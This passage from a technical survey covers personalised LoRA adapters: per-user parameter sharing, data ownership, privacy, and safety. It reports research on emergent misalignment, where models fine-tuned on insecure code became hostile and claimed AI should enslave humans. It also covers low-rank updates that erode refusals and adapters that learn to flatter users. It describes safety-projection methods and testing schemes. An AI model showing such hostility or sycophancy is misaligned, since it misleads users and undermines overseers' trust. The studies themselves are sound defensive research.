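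Scores for predicting the user's real text improved for only 40% of users. The teacher may be the cause, because when the researchers replaced it with a penalty that favoured small coefficients, these scores improved for 98% of users, while ROUGE-1 was almost the same, at 34.03.

### How little can each user keep?

Other methods divide the adapter in different places. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PLUME*, train one rank-64 adapter for the task and insert a small personal matrix $C_u$ between its two halves:

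$$\Delta W_u = B\,C_u A .$$

The shared $A$ still detects patterns in the input and the shared $B$ supplies possible corrections, but $C_u$ determines which pattern leads to which correction. PLUME also adds a private rank-4 adapter. Together, $C_u$ and this adapter use 11.4 million weights per user, compared with 168 million for a rank-64 private adapter, and they perform about as well on most of the five writing tasks. A smaller version with 3.7 million weights did better than the rank-64 adapter on both of the short writing tasks.

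PLUME relies less on sharing than it first appears to, because 92% of the 11.4 million weights are an ordinary private adapter and only the other 0.9 million are in the matrices $C_u$. In the smaller version, removing the private layer-by-layer part hurt performance most and removing $C_u$ hurt it least. The saving also looks large partly because PLUME is compared with rank-64 adapters. The rank-8 private adapters in Sui and colleagues' tests had 4.19 million weights, not many more than PLUME's smaller version.

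Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, go much further with LatentPersonal. They share $A$ and $B$ and give each user a single vector $z_u$, which works like a set of volume controls:

$$\Delta W_u = B\,\text{diag}(z_u)\,A .$$

An encoder infers $z_u$ from the user's examples, without any training for that user, and every layer uses the same vector. A penalty limits how much the vector can record about the examples, to discourage it from storing their topics along with the user's tastes. With one example per user, this method had the best score for personalised content on all four datasets. On one of them it scored 5.95, compared with 5.64 for Profile-to-PEFT and 5.57 for LoRA trained on that single example. With eight examples, either LoRA or putting the examples in the prompt did slightly better on three of the four datasets.

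| Method | Shared by all users | Kept for each user | Training for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private adapters (OPPU) | Task adapter | 4.19 million weights at rank 8 | Full |
| PLUME | Task adapter | 3.7 or 11.4 million weights | Full |
| LINEUP | Bank of factors, correction matrices | 8 trained numbers and 32 history scores | Ten steps |
| LatentPersonal | $A$, $B$ and an encoder | One vector | None |
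| Profile-to-PEFT | Hypernetwork | History and its summary | None |
| Google's phone design | Hypernetwork | 0.63 million weights at rank 4 | None |

### Unusual users

The last four methods in the table more or less confine a user to combinations of what other people wanted. For example, a blind user whose screen reader handles tables badly might want every comparison in plain sentences with the conclusion first. If nobody in the training population wanted this, the bank may contain no factor for it, and eight numbers may not be enough to add one. More examples from the user would help the method find the closest available mixture, but that mixture could still be wrong. A private adapter isn't limited to these mixtures and would keep improving with more examples.

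The problem would be hard to see in average scores. If one user in a hundred lost ten points, the average would fall by a tenth of a point, which is less than the variation between LINEUP's training runs.

Tan and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They grouped users by their profiles and tested Profile-to-PEFT on small, isolated groups that it had not seen in training. It averaged 58.1% on classification, while private adapters averaged 52.8%. On product ratings, the private adapters again did better. These results are more encouraging than Augenstein and colleagues' warning about unusual users. But someone with an isolated profile may just write about unusual subjects and have ordinary tastes. The private adapters also had the same handicap as before.

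The mix of users in the training data matters. When Tan and colleagues increased the number of groups in the training data from 10 to 50, the classification F1 score for these isolated users rose from about 0.51 to 0.56. Adding more users without adding variety barely helped. A provider with a limited budget should therefore prioritise varied needs over a larger number of users.

The provider could also keep private adapters as a fallback. Everyone would start with the shared method, and the provider would set aside some of each person's records for testing. If a small private adapter predicted those records clearly better than the shared method did, that person would get one. This would cost the provider little if few people needed one.

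Nobody has yet shown that one short code can describe how a person, even one with ordinary tastes, wants help with emails, programming and medical questions. LINEUP trains a separate bank for each task, and Profile-to-PEFT's test users each do only one task.

### Who owns the personal part?

A private adapter is a file that its user could keep, delete or take to another service that runs the same base model. LINEUP's eight numbers are useless without the provider's bank and correction matrices. They don't even have a fixed meaning, because for any invertible matrix $R$,

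$$V c_u = (VR)(R^{-1}c_u),$$

so a provider could change both the matrix and the code and leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. A user who left would have to start again from their history, and so might everyone else whenever the provider retrained the shared parts.

A small code has a privacy advantage because eight 16-bit numbers hold at most 128 bits, far too few to store a user's messages. They could still reveal a sensitive fact such as a political leaning, which might take only one bit. Anyone who also had the history scores could learn more.

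The phone design lets users keep their examples and a complete adapter on their own device. This protects them only while the adapter stays there, since Tan and colleagues warn that someone might recover sensitive information from a generated adapter. The design also depends on a hypernetwork trained on people's examples. Augenstein and colleagues propose processing those examples inside secure server hardware, but leave for later work how well training would go with a formal privacy guarantee. If one of those people later wanted their data removed, the provider might have to retrain the hypernetwork that everyone else relies on, because deleting a file would not be enough.

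## Can small updates damage safety or honesty?

Eight trained weights are too few to store a user's messages, but they can still affect how a model handles every request. The number of trained weights limits how complicated a change can be, not how strong it is or how many topics it affects.

A rank-1 adapter can only add multiples of one column, $B$, to a matrix's output, but it will do so in nearly every answer if $A$ responds to something that nearly every prompt contains, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. Doubling $B$ doubles what the adapter adds without increasing the number of weights. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) cites evidence that one or a few directions largely control whether a model refuses a harmful request. An update that happens to weaken such a direction would affect refusals on every subject.

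### When a narrow lesson spreads

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws and no warning about them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions on other subjects, and sometimes asserted that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, compared with 0% before training. For GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50%. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment. The rate depends heavily on the questions, and Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that it was only 6% on a broader set of 48.

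Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on flawed code that the user had explicitly requested, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers causes the spread, not just their content. If so, a provider that only scans a user's data for dangerous topics could miss the problem.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that smaller updates to Qwen2.5-32B produced more misaligned answers. After training on the same flawed code, the model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time with rank-1 LoRA, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, the rate was 0.3%, averaged over four runs. The rank-1 adapter had barely learned to write insecure code.

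Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that a large update has enough capacity to learn the specific flaws, while a small one reduces the training loss more easily by strengthening a general harmful persona that the model already contains. The evidence is limited. Each rank had only one run, and the rank-64 adapters also reached a lower training loss, so the cause may be how far training went, not rank alone. One of five rank-32 runs showed no effect. In the 7B and 14B versions of the model, the rate stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

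Full fine-tuning isn't generally safer than LoRA. It produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time when the training data contained bad medical advice instead of flawed code. A model can keep its mathematical ability and still become hostile, so the fact that LoRA usually forgets less doesn't show that it is safer.

### Where does the change occur?

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the instruction-tuned model, and a misaligned model made by training the instruction-tuned one on insecure code. At each layer, Giordani used the difference between the average hidden states of the pretrained and instruction-tuned models as the alignment direction. Along this direction, the misaligned model stayed close to the instruction-tuned one in the early layers but moved back towards the pretrained one from the middle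 layers onwards. Giordani concludes that training on insecure code erodes earlier alignment and adds nothing new.

As in the patching experiments, the weights responsible could lie lower than the layer where the drift becomes visible.

Nadaf looked for the harmful persona before any harmful training. He or she ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same responses twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. Because the wording was identical, the difference in hidden states reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf extracted four directions for each of four subjects, including code. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. If the same directions represent recklessness in every subject, training a model to be reckless in one could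 plausibly make it reckless in others.

Removing these directions from the hidden states throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Removing a random subspace of the same size from the hidden states had no effect. Removing the original directions from the weight gradients instead also had no effect.

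Drake and Eberstadt tried a related intervention, steering Qwen2.5-32B away from its persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but the misalignment rate rose from about 19% to 28%. This doesn't directly contradict Nadaf's result, because Nadaf removed several directions and they steered along only one. Still, a provider can't assume that suppressing a known bad direction during training will make the model safer.

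Inoculation prompting worked better in Drake and Eberstadt's test, reducing misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero in a rank-32 adapter trained on flawed code. The method adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leaves it out after training. The model can fit the examples by following the instruction, so training is less likely to change its general character.

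### Projecting updates away from unsafe directions

Even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so several methods try to filter the update itself. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the change that a developer's chat training made to each matrix:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}, \qquad C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}.$$

After ordinary LoRA training, the method compares each layer's correction $\Delta W$ with $C\Delta W$. If their cosine similarity is below a threshold $\tau$, it replaces $\Delta W$ with $C\Delta W$. This takes no extra data or training.

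The table gives results for harmless training data. A judge model scored harmfulness from 1 (safest) to 5. For Alpaca, a set of general instructions, usefulness is an MT-Bench score out of 10. For the dialogue task, it is word overlap with human summaries.

| Model and data | Harmfulness before | With LoRA | With Safe LoRA | Usefulness, LoRA | Usefulness, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 1.06 | 2.25 | 1.09 | 5.06 | 5.62 |
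| Llama-2-7B-Chat, dialogue summaries | 1.06 | 1.27 | 1.06 | 49.6% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, dialogue summaries | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.15 | 49.0% | 47.6% |

Safe LoRA removed nearly all the damage from Llama-2 and made it slightly more useful. Llama-3 had little damage to repair, and the method lowered its usefulness by 1.4 points. Safe LoRA altered about 11% of the adapted layers in Llama-2 and 35% in Llama-3.

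Hsu and colleagues call $C$ a projection, but it also rescales the update. Suppose chat training changed a matrix by $V$, which has strengths 0.3 and 0.1 in two directions. Then $C$ multiplies an update by about 0.28 in the first direction and 0.03 in the second. For a matrix with 4,096 rows, the average factor is $\lVert V\rVert_F/4096$. A typical attention matrix has a norm far below 4,096, and $V$ is only the change to that matrix, so $C$ shrinks the update to almost nothing in most directions. Safe LoRA may therefore work partly by removing most of the adapter's effect in the layers it selects. Deleting the adapter from those layers would be a useful comparison.

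In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) retested Safe LoRA on four models for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. They trained several versions with each method. The table shows the most accurate version for each method, with the percentage of its answers to 1,840 unsafe prompts that a classifier flagged as harmful.

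| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, Safe LoRA | Harmful, LoRA | Harmful, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1% | 69.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 72.8% | 79.1% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 76.8% | 81.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

On mathematics, Safe LoRA reduced harmful answers in all three models and made both Qwen models more accurate. On science, it lowered accuracy and increased harmful answers in both models shown. Choosing the safest version instead of the most accurate one reduced Llama's rate of harmful answers on science to 3.3%, but left it six points less accurate than with plain LoRA. Even the safest version of Qwen3-8B gave more harmful answers than plain LoRA.

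One practical difficulty is choosing the threshold $\tau$. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which introduces a related method, also tests Safe LoRA and reports tuning $\tau$ between 0.1 and 1.0. A more basic objection is that $V$ contains everything chat training taught the model, including how to format an answer, and there may be no separate safety component to extract. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compares the main directions of helpful and harmful weight updates and finds that they overlap strongly. If both kinds of learning use the same directions, no projection can remove one and keep the other. *CSULoRA* (2026) weakens the parts of an update that lie outside the estimated safe subspace, whereas a strict projection might discard them.

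SaLoRA builds its protection into training and doesn't need the base model. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, run about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the original model and find the main directions $U$ in each layer's output. The adapted layer then computes

$$h = Wx + (I - UU^\top)BAx .$$

The fixed matrix $I - UU^\top$ removes any part of the correction that lies along $U$. For example, if $U$ is the first axis, a correction of $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$. This restriction makes training harder, so the method also starts $A$ and $B$ from directions that matter for the new task.

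Li and colleagues protect these directions because of a test they ran on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained a linear probe on the original model to recognise harmful prompts with safe responses. After ordinary LoRA training, the probe's accuracy fell by more than ten points in every layer, so the adapter had changed the features the probe relied on. They report that SaLoRA kept models safer than other LoRA methods while matching or beating them on the new tasks. They also criticise Safe LoRA as sensitive to its settings.

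SaLoRA guarantees only that one layer's correction stays away from $U$. The altered output then passes through later nonlinear layers, where it can still change what the model refuses. SaLoRA also protects only the features identified from 300 prompts. Nadaf found that removing directions from the weight gradients didn't prevent misalignment, which is another reason for caution.

### Freezing the layers that matter for safety

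Selective tuning can also be used in reverse, by leaving the adapter out of the layers that seem most important for safety. The middle layers are the natural candidates, because the drift Giordani reported begins there, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman found them the best place to train refusals.

The middle layers also did best in several of the experiments on preferences and reasoning, so freezing them could block the change the user wants. Freezing them wouldn't fully protect their behaviour either. If a frozen layer triggers a refusal whenever its input exceeds 5 along some direction, an adapter in a lower layer can stop the refusal by reducing that input from 6 to 4. Training only the layers above the frozen ones avoids this problem, but those layers can still override a refusal, and the top layers did poorly at learning preferences.

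*SafeMERGE* trains every layer, then finds the layers whose updates have moved away from the safe subspace and merges only those with the matching layers of a safety-tuned model. This avoids choosing the layers in advance, but the choice depends on the same kind of subspace and threshold that Safe LoRA uses.

### Using LoRA to add safety

A small update can also help safety. Models that reason at length before answering often come to refuse fewer harmful requests as they learn to reason, so developers then repeat their safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that this restores safety but makes the models worse at reasoning.

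Xue and Mirzasoleiman repeated the procedure with LoRA on three reasoning models of 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, using harmful requests paired with refusals. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did on two safety benchmarks, and kept their mathematics, science and programming scores close to the originals. The 14B model lost a little on programming and the 8B model a little on competition mathematics, while the 7B model improved slightly. Rank-1 updates were enough to get these results. In the 14B model, adapting one MLP matrix in 16 of the 48 layers worked nearly as well as adapting it in all of them, provided those 16 were in the middle.

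They explain the result with a simplified linear model. Let $\Theta$ be the matrix that solves the original task. Its intrinsic dimension,

$$\text{intdim}(\Theta) = \frac{\lVert\Theta\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Theta\rVert_2^2},$$

is the total squared strength of its directions divided by that of the strongest, so it is high when the task uses many directions about equally. If LoRA's rank exceeds what the new task needs by $\Delta$, then, under their assumptions, the loss on the original task is at most about

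$$L_0 \cdot \frac{\Delta}{\text{intdim}(\Theta)},$$

where $L_0$ is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. Using rank 8 for a rank-1 task gives $\Delta = 7$. With an intrinsic dimension of 118.5, the bound is 6% of $L_0$. With 15.5 it is 45%, and with 1.2 it is no use at all. LoRA should therefore do least harm when the new behaviour is simple and the old ability is complex.

The theory predicts that LoRA will work less well when the ability being preserved is simpler. LoRA did fail to give a good trade-off on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which had no special reasoning training, but that model is also much smaller than the others, so its size could be the reason.

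*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) gives a related explanation. LoRA's safety updates had a similarity below 0.1 with the model's main directions, compared with above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. They also disturbed the hidden states less on harmless inputs. This is surprising because Shuttleworth and colleagues found that new, dissimilar directions cause forgetting. Perhaps a new direction does little harm if ordinary prompts rarely activate it.

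A provider could train one safety adapter, merge it into the shared model, and add personal adapters on top. A personal adapter of equal rank has enough freedom to cancel the protection, so the provider would have to test the combination. The provider should also include harmless questions that sound dangerous, because training only on refusals could make a model refuse too much.

### Adapters that learn to flatter

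Personalisation can damage honesty even if the model still refuses every dangerous request. *OP-Bench* (2026) distinguishes three forms of sycophancy in assistants that remember their users: accepting a false statement, confirming a memory that isn't in the record, and always taking the user's side in a moral dispute. Deng's adapters rarely recognised that a user had never mentioned something, which is similar to the second form.

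Most of the recent measurements are of models given personal information in the prompt. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that user memory profiles often made models agree with the user more, though not GPT 5.1. But a model can become kinder to a user without becoming less honest. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), seven of nine models used significantly more validating language when they had personal information about someone asking for a moral judgement. The information didn't systematically change whom they blamed. For open-ended advice, personalised answers were warmer but accepted the user's framing of the problem less often.

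An adapter could be worse for honesty than a profile in the prompt, because training can reward agreement directly. Suppose a user has rated 100 pairs of answers. In 90, the preferred answer is shorter, and in the other 10, it agrees with a false belief about medicine. DPO treats all 100 pairs alike, so the adapter learns to agree as well as to be brief, and it may start agreeing with false beliefs about other subjects. Emergent misalignment shows that such spread is possible, but the weak transfer between types of sycophancy in the head-tuning experiments suggests that it isn't inevitable.

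The most direct remedy is to separate style from substance in the training pairs. For each of the 10 medical questions, the provider could write a correct answer in the short style the user likes and label it as preferred over the agreeable false one. The adapter would then learn brevity from all 100 pairs without being rewarded for false answers. Moral and political questions are harder, because a preference for one set of values can be legitimate. For these questions, the provider could personalise which considerations an answer emphasises, but still require it to state relevant facts and serious objections.

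*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) varies whether the profile matches the user and, separately, whether the earlier conversation contains personal material. A similar design would suit adapters well, with each person given their own adapter, a stranger's adapter and one trained on impersonal text. If all three made the model more agreeable, the cause would be the training in general. If only the person's own adapter did, the model would have learned to flatter that person.

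### Private data in an adapter

A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, and even a rank-1 adapter can hold millions of bits. Tan, Du and Feng showed with planted codes that supervised training can store such details, so the risk of leaking them is greatest for adapters that learn to reproduce a user's emails or messages. Anyone who has the adapter file and the same base model can prompt the combined model as often as they like.

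A provider can measure this before release by adding random codes to copies of the training data. If there are $N$ possible codes, and the adapted model ranks the true one in position $k$ by probability, then

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2 k .$$

With a million possible codes, a true code ranked first has an exposure of about 20 bits, and one ranked in the middle has 1 bit. Consistently high values mean the adapter is memorising details. Removing names and numbers from the data, training for fewer passes, or moving facts into a retrieval store should reduce the risk. A retrieval store also lets the user see and delete individual facts.

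### Testing and withdrawing an adapter

Safety tests can give misleading results on a fine-tuned model. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to answer multiple-choice questions with one letter, and the model then answered many safety prompts the same way. The classifier flagged many of these meaningless replies as harmful. Results also depended on the benchmark, with Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics looking safer than the original on one set of prompts and less safe on another. The researchers recommend measuring whether answers are coherent alongside any safety score, and their results support using several benchmarks and more than one judge.

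The test prompts should also match the format of the adapter's training data. Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when a question had the same format as the training examples, so safety questions for an adapter trained on emails should be written as emails.

Rare failures need many samples. If 1% of an adapter's answers are harmful, 300 independent answers will miss the problem about 5% of the time, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. For a million users, that is 300 million answers to generate and judge. A cheaper screen could use Nadaf's margin, which compares the probabilities of fixed good and bad answers:

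$$M = \text{average}\left[\log p(y^{\text{bad}} \mid q) - \log p(y^{\text{good}} \mid q)\right].$$

The provider would compute the margin $M$ with each adapter on and off, without generating any text, and run full tests on the adapters that raised it most. $M$ can change for harmless reasons, so it is better for choosing which adapters to test than for rejecting them. The full tests should include questions on which the user is wrong and others on which the user is right.

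If an adapter fails, the provider can easily withdraw it unless it has been merged into the model's weights. The server stops loading the file, and the user's next request goes to the shared model. The server should also clear any keys and values it stored for that user, since the adapter affected them. For a merged adapter or a surgically tuned block, the provider has to restore the original weights from a saved copy. Subtracting a merged adapter may not recover them exactly because of rounding.

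Repairing a bad adapter is less reliable than removing it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used rank-1 and rank-32 adapters to make Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct broadly misaligned, then trained it on safe financial advice. About 40 examples seemed to fix the model, which then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the repaired model could become misaligned again. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the harmful directions out of the weights after training, but none removed the misaligned tendency. A provider should therefore go back to the shared model, correct the user's data and train a new adapter.
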